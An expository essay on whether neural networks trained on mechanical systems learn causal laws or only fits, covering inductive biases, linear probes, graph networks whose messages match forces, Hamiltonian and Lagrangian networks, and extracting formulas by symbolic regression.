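# Inductive biases, learned causal laws, and whether neural networks contain theories

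## What it means for a network to learn a law

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. During training, a computer feeds the function examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. Neural networks now predict the shapes of proteins and the next word of a sentence, often very accurately. This accuracy raises the question, in machine learning, physics and the philosophy of science, of whether a network that predicts a system well has stored the law that governs the system or only a close fit to its training data. A further question is whether what it stores counts as a theory. Most experiments on these questions use systems from mechanics, because physicists already know the laws of falling bodies, springs and planets and can check a claimed discovery against them.

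### Why data alone do not fix the function

Engineers call the error measure the loss, and they hold back some examples as test data to check how the trained network does on new cases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the most common design, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and replaces any negative result with zero. A stack of these layers produces a surface of many flat patches joined at their edges, and training shifts the patches until they lie close to the data. On this description, a network is a very flexible curve fitter. A network that scores perfectly on its training data may only have memorized it. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which networks with millions of parameters fitted random labels perfectly, although the same kind of network predicted new cases well when the labels were real.

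The difficulty is older than computers. Suppose someone drops a ball and records how far it has fallen at one-second intervals: 0, 5, 20 and 45 metres (rounding the acceleration of gravity to 10 metres per second squared). The curve y = 5t² passes through all four points. So does

y = 5t² + c·t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. With c = 0 the predicted fall after four seconds is 80 metres. With c = 1 it is 104, and with c = −1 it is 56. A fifth measurement would settle the value of c, but new rivals with one more factor would then fit all five points.

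More than one function can fit the same data, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) traces the point to Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that any set of observations is consistent with contradictory generalisations, and to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who applied it to machines in 1980. Mitchell wrote that a learner with no preference among the candidate functions would classify new cases no better than a program that stored its examples and looked them up. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related mathematical result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that if any function could have produced the data, no learning method beats another on average, so each method does well only on the functions it is biased towards.

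That lean is the method's inductive bias: whatever makes a learning system prefer some functions over others that fit its training data equally well. The preference is independent of the observed data, as Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, stress in their definition, and it need not be deliberate. It can enter at several places:

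- **Architecture.** A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies one small local rule at every position, which favours functions that treat a shape alike wherever it appears. (Graph networks, which compute a term for each pair of objects, build in a different assumption.)
- **Data format.** Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate of a planet's position into 7,000 bins and gave the network bin labels in place of numbers. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that neighbouring bins then start training as unrelated symbols, and the network has to learn from data that they are close together.
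- **Loss.** Squared error charges less for a near miss than for a wide one. The usual loss for labels depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct bin, so it makes no such distinction.
- **Penalty on complexity.** Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial with many powers of x and adds to the loss a charge on each coefficient that rises with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, countless settings fit perfectly, and the charge favours the line. In the ball example a steep enough charge pushes c towards zero.

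*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that networks tend towards simple functions even before training.

Wilson's penalty is a soft bias because it still allows the complicated curves if the data support them. A hard bias, such as a rule forbidding any power of t above the square, excludes them. Wilson prefers soft biases because, unlike hard ones, they can be overridden by evidence when they are wrong. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, add that built-in structure acts like additional training data, so more data can make up for a weaker bias. This is true only if the data bear on the question still open. A million more drops from rest, timed at the same four instants, would not constrain c any further.

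### Fit, law and causal law

The ball's record also agrees with a rule of a different form:

y(next) = 2·y(now) − y(before) + 10

In words, the ball covers in the next second the distance it covered in the last one, plus 10 metres. From 20 and 45 metres the rule gives 90 − 20 + 10 = 80, exactly as the curve y = 5t² does. (The four positions do not single out this rule either. The rule y(next) = 5·y(before) + 20 also reproduces the 20 and the 45, and it predicts 120.)

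Suppose a ball is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second, and distances are counted downwards from the hand. Its positions at one-second intervals are 0, −15, −20, −15 and 0. For the last position, the curve y = 5t² gives 80, while the step rule correctly gives 2·(−15) − (−20) + 10 = 0. The step rule also works for any other vertical throw, from any height. It is a law, in the sense of a compact rule that holds across many situations, including some unlike those that supplied the data, whereas the curve is a fit to one drop. Goyal and Bengio illustrate the contrast with two equations. Physicists expect E = mc² to hold whatever else changes, but an equation by which a country's output grows 5 per cent a year may describe one period well and then fail.

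*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) measures compactness exactly by adding the length of the model, L(M), to the length of whatever the model fails to predict, L(D|M). A model counts as a compression when the sum is shorter than a plain record of the data. For a single drop, the step rule has little advantage over a curve. But the same short rule covers a thousand different throws, while describing them with separate curves takes a new curve for each throw.

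A law in this sense can still fail when someone interferes. Suppose the dropped ball gets a brief upward kick as it passes the 45-metre mark, so that it reaches 70 metres at the fourth second instead of 80. The step rule gives 140 − 45 + 10 = 105 metres for the next second. This is correct, because the kick cuts the speed from 30 to 20 metres per second, gravity restores it to 30 by the 70-metre mark, and the ball falls 35 metres more. The old curve still gives 125 metres. The general formula y = a + vt + 5t² also gives 125 if the starting position a and starting speed v stay fixed at their release values, even though that formula is correct for every undisturbed throw. A causal law is one that also gives the right answer when something outside the system changes part of it.

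| Rule | Drop from rest, at 4 s | Upward throw, at 4 s | Drop with a kick, at 5 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| y = 5t² | 80 | 80 | 125 |
| y = a + vt + 5t² | 80 | 0 | 125 |
| y(next) = 3·y(now) − 3·y(before) + y(one earlier) | 80 | 0 | 95 |
| y(next) = 2·y(now) − y(before) + 10 | 80 | 0 | 105 |
| True position | 80 | 0 | 105 |

The rule with three past positions works step by step and is right for every undisturbed throw, even on the Moon, since it assumes only that the acceleration is constant. But it predicts wrongly after the kick, because it estimates gravity from a stretch of motion that includes the kick. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that equations can correctly describe how a system develops in time without capturing the mechanism, and that such equations may have no causal meaning. Its example of a purely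 statistical relationship is that the number of storks predicts European birth rates fairly well, though importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

The good step rule also makes an error if the push lasts the whole second instead of an instant. The ball is then at 95 metres at the fifth second, but the rule gives 105 because it has no term for the push. Its predictions are correct again from the sixth second. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) describes the remedy in physics, which is to add the outside push to the equation as another force.

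### Kepler and Newton

Much of the literature uses a planet as its example instead of a ball. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from Sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets further out take longer to complete an orbit. With these laws he could predict planets' positions to a small fraction of a degree. In his *Principia* of 1687, Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a pull towards the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law covers moons, comets and falling bodies.

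Liu and colleagues turn the history into two hypotheses about a network. A Keplerian network fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues the curve. A Newtonian network works out the force from the planet's present position and takes one step forward. For short time steps Δt the Newtonian calculation is approximately

r(next) = 2·r(now) − r(before) − (Δt)²·GM·r(now)/|r(now)|³

where r is the planet's position as seen from the Sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. This is the ball's step rule, with the fixed 10 replaced by a pull that depends on where the planet is.

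Accurate orbits cannot show whether a network has stored the shape of the orbit or the force law, because for one planet circling a fixed sun, each can be derived from the other. *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* (2026) recounts how Newton argued from the ellipse and the equal areas to the inverse-square force. Modern courses start from the force and derive the orbit. If something knocks the planet off its path, the old ellipse no longer predicts its motion, but the force law still does, given the planet's new position and velocity.

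Liu and colleagues call the Keplerian network a curve-fitter, which slightly undersells Kepler's laws. These laws hold for every planet, so they count as laws in the sense used for the ball, though they don't explain what causes the motion. A network that had found them would have found more than a smooth path through recorded points.

### Looking inside the network

A network's outputs often don't show whether it has learned a law, so researchers also examine its internal activity. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A linear probe tests whether a quantity such as speed or force can be read from these numbers. The researcher freezes the network, records its activity h on many inputs, and fits a linear formula, ẑ = W·h + b, to the known values z of the quantity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear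 classifier probes* (2016) introduced the tool under that name, for sorting inputs into classes.

The usual score is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect readings, and 0 means readings no better than guessing the average every time. Suppose the ball's true speeds are 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres per second and a probe reads 2, 9, 21 and 28. The squared errors add up to 10, the squared distances from the average of 15 add up to 500, and R² is 0.98.

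A high R² can hide large errors. Liu and colleagues probed the vectors that represent the 7,000 position bins in Vafa and colleagues' network and found an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. The bins run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), so an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. In the positions recovered by the probe, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

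Even an R² near 1 does not establish that the network uses the quantity in its own predictions, because the probe and the network are trained separately, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the caution. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, extend it with a simulation in which two known quantities generate all the data. Once a layer had about 100 units, a probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly from untrained networks with random weights. The researchers then ran the regression backwards to measure how much of the network's activity the two quantities account for. With 1,024 units, the share was 0.99 in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 in untrained ones. A high R² therefore establishes that a quantity is recoverable, but not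 that the network's activity is organised around it.

### Stored law and stated theory

Suppose a network passes every test with the ball, thrown or kicked, and a probe reads the speed from its activity. Its knowledge is still implicit, in that nothing in the network states the content as a sentence or formula. Goyal and Bengio compare this with everyday human physics: people handle moving objects well and struggle to say what rule connects position with speed. An explicit theory is a set of stated claims, in words or equations, from which a reader can derive consequences and which a reader can examine one by one. With the step rule on paper, anyone can change the 10 to 1.6 and obtain the rule for the Moon, or delete it and see that a ball without gravity keeps a constant speed. In a network the same 10 may lie spread over thousands of weights that also do other work, with no single place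 to make the change. Liu and colleagues concede as much about their own probes, which found force in the network but no equation, and only because the researchers knew to look for force. (Symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit, is the main attempt to close that gap.)

What a network stores is therefore a separate question from whether that counts as a theory. Experimenters can answer the first by throwing the ball differently, kicking it, probing the network's activity, and altering that activity to see how the output changes. The second also depends on what a theory has to be. Freeborn, for example, thinks that networks often capture real regularities but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of the ball-predicting network and accept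 that it stores a causal law, but still disagree about whether it contains a theory because only one of them requires a theory to have stated claims.

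## The case for building physical structure into the network

Countless curves fit the ball's four positions. An engineer can rule out many of them before training by designing a network that can only compute motion the way mechanics does. Supporters of this approach expect it to predict better. They also make the stronger claim that a network whose structure matches its subject will, as it learns to predict, store the subject's laws where a researcher can find them.

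The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from graph networks. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. They found the force between each pair of particles inside some of the networks, although the training data did not include these forces.

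### From pairs of bodies to accelerations

A graph network treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as an edge between two nodes. Every node carries a list of properties v, such as mass, charge, position and velocity. The network then works in three steps:

1. For each pair, a small network called the edge function, φᵉ, takes the properties of the receiving body and the sending body and computes a vector, the message.
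2. The graph network adds up all the messages that arrive at a body, component by component.
3. A second small network, the node function φᵛ, takes the receiving body's own properties and the summed message and computes the body's acceleration.

In one line, the acceleration of body i is

aᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ))

Newtonian mechanics has the same form. The gravitational pull of one body on another depends only on those two bodies, so it could be the output of an edge function. The pulls on a body add up to a net force, a property physicists call superposition, just as the network sums the edge outputs at each node. A node function can then divide the net force by the body's mass to get its acceleration.

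The designers therefore build much of the structure into the network. It applies the same edge function to every pair of bodies, so whatever it learns from one pair carries over to the others. Bodies can affect each other only in pairs, their effects are summed, and the order in which the data list the bodies makes no difference. But the designers don't supply the force law. In the experiments, the edge function φᵉ had two hidden layers of 300 units, enough to approximate almost any function of two bodies. The messages don't have to be forces either. Cranmer and colleagues caution that the comparison with mechanics is only meant as an explanation, since messages may have far more components than a force.

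### Why short messages should be forces

Suppose body A has a mass of 2, and bodies B and C exert forces of (3, 0) and (0, 4) on it. The net force is (3, 4) and the acceleration is (1.5, 2). A graph network whose messages equal the forces can predict this acceleration correctly, but so can a network whose messages swap the two components of every force and double them. Its messages are (0, 6) and (8, 0), which sum to (8, 6), and the node function can swap the components back and divide by 4 to get (1.5, 2).

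Other encodings fail because the network adds the messages together. If each message were the square of the force, two pulls of 3 and 4 in the same direction would give 9 + 16 = 25. The square root of 25 is 5, but the net force is 7.

An appendix to the 2020 paper turns this into a general argument, which leaves mass aside for simplicity. Let f₁ and f₂ be the true forces on a body from two others, and e₁ and e₂ the messages. If the network predicts perfectly, then

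φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂

If it also predicts perfectly when only one other body is present, then φᵛ(e₁) = f₁ and φᵛ(e₂) = f₂. Putting these into the first equation gives

φᵛ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵛ(e₁) + φᵛ(e₂)

A continuous function with this property is linear, so the node function can only rotate, stretch or mix the components of the summed message. If the message has as many components as the force, this operation has an inverse, and each message in a network that predicts correctly must be a linear transformation of the true force.

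Cranmer and colleagues call this a rough sketch. One gap is that the linear operation may depend on the receiving body's properties, so the messages can differ from the forces by a factor such as that body's mass. An earlier paper, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019), also uses the word "force" loosely. For one of its laws, it gives the true force as the sender's mass divided by the distance. This leaves out the receiver's mass, so a physicist would call it a contribution to the acceleration.

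The assumption of perfect prediction for any number of bodies matters more. A network sees a fixed number of bodies in training, and with long messages it can get those cases right in another way. In one arrangement described in the 2019 paper, each message passes on the sender's mass and position in separate slots of the vector, and the node function computes the forces from them. This arrangement might fail with an extra body. To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on systems of four or six bodies in three dimensions and then added more. The error rose sharply for networks whose messages had more than three components. It stayed much lower for networks with two or three components. The researchers interpret the two-component messages as a projection of the force.

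### Forces in the messages

For the 2020 experiment, the researchers simulated systems of 4 or 8 particles in two and three dimensions under six force laws: a pull that falls off as 1/r, one that falls off as 1/r², electric charges, springs, springs with damping, and a force that switches off at short range. They ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps each, with random masses and starting positions. The graph network's task was to predict every particle's acceleration from the state of the system at one instant.

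They trained the network in four ways. The standard version had messages of 100 components, with no restriction on their use. The bottleneck version had only as many components as the force, two or three. The third version kept the 100 components but added an L1 penalty to the loss. This penalty grows with the absolute size of each component, so it pushes towards zero any component that does little to improve the predictions. The fourth version, labelled KL, drew each component at random from a normal distribution and penalised the network when that distribution departed from one with mean 0 and variance 1.

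After training, the researchers picked the two or three message components that varied most (for the KL version, those that differed most from a standard normal distribution) and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. This table gives R², the share of the messages' variation that the forces account for.

| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
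| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |

The bottleneck column contains the strongest evidence for built-in structure. Across four laws, the messages are almost exactly the true forces, up to a linear transformation, as the argument in the appendix predicts. Like the reversed regression of Kutluozen and colleagues, this fit is more demanding than an ordinary linear probe. It predicts the messages' leading components from the forces, so a score near 1 means that those components contain almost nothing else. The node function receives information about the other bodies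 only through the messages, so the forces are part of a bottleneck network's calculation.

The L1 penalty did as well as the bottleneck on gravity and springs, without anyone telling the network how many components a force has. It failed on charges, where it scored 0.004 in two dimensions against the bottleneck's 0.947. The paper doesn't explain why. The table omits the damped springs and the force that switches off.

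The standard network's results count against the simplest form of the claim. It had the edge function, the sum and the node function, so its architecture matched mechanics as well as the others did, but its leading message components were almost unrelated to the forces. The forces might still be recoverable from all 100 components together, which this test did not examine. The standard network also predicted about as well as the others. On the 2D inverse-square law, its prediction error was 1.6, compared with 1.6 for the bottleneck and 1.2 for the L1 version. On 3D charges, the L1 network had the lowest error of the four, 0.94, but its messages scored 0.002. Training a suitable architecture for prediction was therefore not enough to make the messages represent forces. That also required limiting how much the messages could carry, and the only limit that worked on every law in the table used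 the known dimension of the force.

Where the messages matched the forces, Cranmer and colleagues could fit formulas to the messages. They used the same method to find a new formula for clumps of dark matter.

### One energy function instead of many forces

Physicists can also describe a mechanical system by a single quantity, its energy, and derive all the motion from that. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built a network on this principle. It takes the positions q and momenta p of a system and outputs one number, H. The designers then compute the motion from the slopes of H, using equations that William Hamilton introduced in the nineteenth century:

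dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Training compares these slopes with the observed rates of change. The network never receives a value for the energy.

For a pendulum with a mass and length of 1, where q is the angle from the vertical and g the strength of gravity, the correct function is

H = p²/2 + g(1 − cos q)

For a frictionless pendulum, Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −g·sin q. As the pendulum swings, H changes at the rate (g·sin q)·p + p·(−g·sin q) = 0. The same cancellation occurs for any function H, so a Hamiltonian network conserves its output even before training, apart from small errors in the numerical solution.

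The structure guarantees that the network conserves some quantity, but the network still has to learn the right one from data. Suppose it learns Ĥ = p²/2 + g·q²/2, which is nearly right for small swings. If the modelled pendulum starts from rest at 90 degrees, Ĥ stays constant as it swings down. But the true energy at the start was g, and at the bottom p²/2 equals 1.23g, so the pendulum has gained 23 per cent in true energy.

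In practice the learned quantity came close to the true energy. Greydanus and colleagues compared a Hamiltonian network with a plain one that outputs the rates of change directly. On a frictionless spring, the two had nearly the same error at single moments (0.036 and 0.037), but over long predictions the error in energy was 0.170 for the plain network and 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network. On the ideal pendulum, the Hamiltonian network reduced the energy error less, from 0.042 to 0.025. For two bodies in orbit, the plain network's prediction had completely left the true path after one revolution, while the Hamiltonian network's was only slightly off.

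Greydanus and colleagues also tested both networks on measurements of a real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction. The Hamiltonian network had a larger error than the plain one when predicting single moments (0.0060 against 0.0022), but a much smaller error in energy (0.014 against 0.39). It kept the energy roughly constant, although the real pendulum's energy was falling. They call this a fundamental limitation, because a network that must conserve a quantity cannot represent friction.

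Later designs differ in how they represent the energy. *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) describes two common variants, one with a single network for the whole energy and one with separate networks for kinetic energy (due to motion) and potential energy (due to position), and notes that such networks typically learn systems with few variables. Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network to learn the energy as a sum of one term per particle and one term per pair. Because an energy is a single number, the message needs only one component, and there is no need to choose its length. On springs, this version had smaller errors than all four force-based networks (0.010 in three dimensions, against 0.090 for the L1 version), but on 3D charges its error was more than three times that of the L1 version.

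Lagrangian networks start from positions and velocities instead of positions and momenta. They use the Lagrangian, which is kinetic minus potential energy, and again obtain the accelerations from its derivatives. Engineers often prefer these networks because a machine's velocities are usually easy to estimate, while its momenta also depend on how its mass is distributed.

### Where the benefit comes from

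These networks build in several assumptions at once, so their success does not show which one is responsible. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) examined the assumptions separately. They compared against a plain network that outputs the state's rate of change, which a numerical solver then adds up over time.

The usual explanation for the advantage of Hamiltonian networks is that they conserve energy. They did violate the true energy less than plain networks, but only because their predicted paths were better. Among models with equally accurate paths, the type of network made little difference to the energy error, and for both types the error grew steadily with time. This happens because the networks are trained on slopes. Two functions can have nearly the same slope everywhere and still drift far apart in value, so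 a network can fit the motion closely while conserving a quantity that is not the true energy.

Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, so a cloud of nearby starting states keeps its volume even if it stretches and bends. When Gruver and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the plain network towards symplecticity, its long predictions did not noticeably improve.

A much simpler assumption closed most of the gap. In mechanics, velocity is the rate at which position changes, and forces directly change only the velocity. The researchers built the first fact into the plain network, so it had to learn only the acceleration. This "second-order" network matched the Hamiltonian one on many systems. A gap remained where the data used angles, as for a chain of pendulums, but not for pendulums made of springs and described in x and y coordinates. With angles, the formula for the energy is much shorter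 than the formula for the accelerations, so the energy is easier to learn.

They then tested the networks in MuJoCo, a simulator of walking and hopping robots, where feet hit the ground and motors add energy. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain networks on every MuJoCo system tested, and the second-order network did best. But on two systems outside MuJoCo, a pendulum among magnets and a rotor, the plain network beat both structured networks. Gruver and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the difficulty of training the structured ones.

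This is a serious objection to the claim that more physics in the network is always better. It is a weaker objection to building in physics at all, because the second-order assumption is itself physical knowledge. The ball's step rule and the graph networks that predict accelerations both depend on it. Gruver and colleagues also measured how well networks predict, and a network could predict equally well with or without a readable energy function inside. Their explanation also doesn't cover the original network of Greydanus and colleagues, which output the whole energy at once, with nothing to tie velocity to momentum, and still cut the energy error on the spring by a factor of more than 400.

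### Friction and an industrial robot

The results so far date from 2019 to 2022 and come mostly from simulations without friction. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, add friction to the structure and test the network on real machines. Their network learns the parts of one equation:

M(q)·q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∇V(q) = τ − D(q, q̇)·q̇

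Here q is the joint angles, q̇ their speeds, q̈ their accelerations, and τ the torque from the motors. The network learns the inertia M, the potential energy V and the friction D, and c is calculated from M. The design forces the friction term to remove energy whenever the machine moves and to be zero when it stands still.

The last condition prevents gravity from being modeled as friction. Earlier designs added an unrestricted network for all the forces that a Lagrangian leaves out. Such a network can do the whole calculation, with V set to zero and gravity included among the "friction" forces. But gravity also pulls on an arm at rest, so a term that vanishes at rest cannot represent it.

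Seabourne and Cicirello prove that this determines the parts. Suppose we know the torque for every position, speed and acceleration. Changing only the acceleration changes the torque by an amount that determines the inertia M, and M determines c. When the arm is held still, friction is zero and the torque gives the slope of the potential energy V. Any remaining torque when the arm moves must be friction. Two networks that both predict perfectly can therefore differ only by a constant added to V, which has no effect on the motion. As with the graph network's messages, a tight enough structure leaves almost no freedom in what a perfectly predicting network stores. The proof does not cover finite, noisy data. It also fails for a machine without motors, because doubling the inertia, potential energy and friction together leaves the free motion unchanged.

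The tests began with a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, whose chaotic motion magnifies small errors. The score was the time until the predicted angle of the lower rod was off by 180 degrees, up to a limit of 5 seconds. In a simulation without friction, the ordinary Lagrangian network did about as well as the new one. The researchers then added friction about 50,000 times weaker than gravity, 5 per cent of what they had estimated for their laboratory pendulum. This removed the ordinary Lagrangian network's whole advantage over an unstructured network. At full friction, the ordinary Lagrangian network lasted 1.59 seconds, the unstructured network 3.28 and the new one 4.16.

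On the real pendulum, with only five recordings of 11.7 seconds for training, the networks differed less. The new network's predictions stayed accurate for 1.75 seconds, compared with 1.64 for the version with unrestricted extra forces, 1.51 for the ordinary Lagrangian network and 1.48 for the unstructured one. A few of the unstructured network's predictions became unstable in a way no real pendulum could, but none of the new network's did.

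The hardest test used a large industrial arm with six joints, made by the German company KUKA. The networks had to work out the motor torques from the recorded motion, after training on 67 minutes of data. The researchers gave the new network an extra term for the sudden change in friction when a joint reverses direction. These are the average R² values over the six joints:

| Model | R² on the robot's torques |
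|---|---:|
| Lagrangian network with restricted friction | 88.8% |
| Unstructured network | 88.1% |
| Lagrangian network with unrestricted extra forces | 74.4% |
| Linear model | 62.0% |
| Lagrangian network without friction | 57.5% |

The network in the bottom row had to ignore friction, and this wrong assumption made it do worse than a simple linear model. At the top, the right assumptions gained only 0.7 percentage points over no assumptions, averaged over three training runs. So accuracy is a weak reason to prefer the structured network here.

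The better reason to build in physical structure is that it separates inertia, potential energy and friction, so an engineer can inspect each one, or retrain only the friction as the joints wear. But Seabourne and Cicirello evaluated only the torques and did not compare the learned inertia or potential energy with independent measurements of the arm. They take these to be the robot's real properties because of the uniqueness proof, which requires complete and exact data, and their 67 minutes of noisy recordings fall well short of that.

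## How a formula is extracted from a trained network

Even when a graph network's messages match the forces between particles, the force law is spread over the weights of the edge function. To get the law onto paper, Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to the trained network, one part at a time. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network whose parts do separate jobs. In a graph network, the edge function computes the messages and the node function turns their sum into an acceleration.
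2. Run the trained network on many examples and record the inputs and outputs of each part.
3. For each part, search for short formulas that give the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.
4. Choose one of these formulas.
5. Put the chosen formulas into the network in place of the parts.
6. Adjust the constants in the formulas again, this time to fit the original data, because the errors of the earlier steps build up.

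In the particle experiments, the researchers recorded 5,000 examples of the edge function's inputs and output. The inputs were the masses, charges and positions of two bodies. To make the search easier, they converted the positions into displacements (Δx, Δy, Δz) and a distance r. The output was a single message component, usually the one that varied most.

### Searching for formulas

The search in step 3 is symbolic regression. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. Cranmer and colleagues used two programs, the existing package eureqa and their own, PySR. Both run a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection.

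*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) summarises how PySR works. PySR keeps several populations of formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas, usually two, at random from one population and compares them on a mixture of accuracy and simplicity. It usually picks the best one, copies it and changes the copy at random, by replacing an operation, adding or removing a piece, or swapping a piece with another formula. From time to time it also simplifies formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them to another population.

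Suppose the data are the falling ball's positions, 0, 5, 20 and 45 metres, and the program draws the formulas 15·t − 5 and 4·t·t. Each has five elements (numbers, variables and operations), so they are equally complex. The first misses every position by 5 metres. The second gives 0, 4, 16 and 36, an average error of 3.5 metres, so it probably wins. When the program tunes the constant, 4 becomes 5 and the formula fits exactly. Most random changes make a formula worse, so a real search needs very many trials. At the end, PySR lists the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity.

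### Why separate parts help

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. Cranmer and colleagues tried eureqa on the particle data without a network. For a system of six bodies under an inverse-square force, one of the formulas it returned for the acceleration of body 2 fitted the data poorly and included neither the masses nor the position of body 2.

A network with separate parts divides the search into smaller ones. Suppose the true relationship has the form z = f(Σ g(x)), where g applies to each item in a list and f applies to the total, and suppose there are 10⁹ candidate formulas for each function. Without a network, the program sees only x and z, so it has to test every f in combination with every g. That makes 10¹⁸ combinations. With a trained network, it can fit f and g to their own recorded inputs and outputs, which takes about 2 × 10⁹ trials.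 At a million trials per second, the separate searches would take about half an hour and the combined search more than 30,000 years. (A genetic algorithm doesn't test every candidate, so these figures only compare the sizes of the two problems.)

This saving depends on the network splitting the computation the way a short formula would. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without suitable built-in structure may spread one relationship over several parts, so that no single part can be described by a simple formula.

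### Choosing one formula

A longer formula can almost always fit slightly better, so the researchers need a rule for when to stop. They go through the list in order of complexity and give each formula a score:

score = ln(previous error / this error) / (this complexity − previous complexity)

The formula with the highest score wins. Here are three invented candidates:

| Complexity | Error | Score |
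|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | – |
| 9 | 0.03 | ln(0.30/0.03) / 4 ≈ 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.028 | ln(0.03/0.028) / 6 ≈ 0.01 |

Adding four elements to reach complexity 9 cuts the error to a tenth, but adding six more to reach complexity 15 barely reduces it further. The rule therefore selects the formula of complexity 9, even though the one of complexity 15 has the smallest error.

The rule works well on one real list, for a 1/r force in two dimensions, where the highest score, 0.84, goes to a formula of the correct form, (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r². Here m₂ is the mass of the sending body. The result is less clear for the inverse-square force. Based on the errors that Cranmer and colleagues list, −142m₂Δy/r³ scores 0.44 and (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ scores 0.42. Both formulas depend correctly on distance and on the sender's mass, but the shorter one drops the Δx term and has almost nine times the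 error. The rule is a reasonable way to trade accuracy against length, but a slightly higher score is little evidence that a formula is better.

### Reading the recovered force laws

These are some of the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues found for the leading message component, including two that they list as failures:

| Force and type of network | Formula found | Correct form? |
|---|---|---|
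| Springs, 2D, L1 penalty | 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025 | Yes |
| 1/r², 3D, bottleneck | (0.021Δx·m₂ − 0.077Δy·m₂)/r³ | Yes |
| Zero at short range, 2D, L1 penalty | (0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx if r > 2, otherwise 0) − 0.038 | Yes |
| Springs, 3D, KL penalty | 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz | No |
| 1/r, 3D, standard | (0.041 + m₂·(0.021 if Δz > 0, otherwise 0.067))/r | No |

The inverse-square formula divides Δx and Δy by r³. Since Δx/r and Δy/r only give a direction, the strength falls off as 1/r², as in Newton's law. The numbers 0.021 and −0.077 have no physical meaning, because a message component can be any mixture of the components of the force. Newton's force is proportional to both masses, but the formula contains only the sender's mass and not m₁, the mass of the receiving body.

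The mass m₁ is missing because the network was trained to predict accelerations. A body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass, so m₁ cancels out. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same gap. They point out that the network can split this calculation in two ways. The edge function can compute forces and the node function can divide by m₁, or the edge function can compute each sender's contribution to the acceleration and the node function can pass on the total. Both give the same predictions, so they fit the training data equally well.

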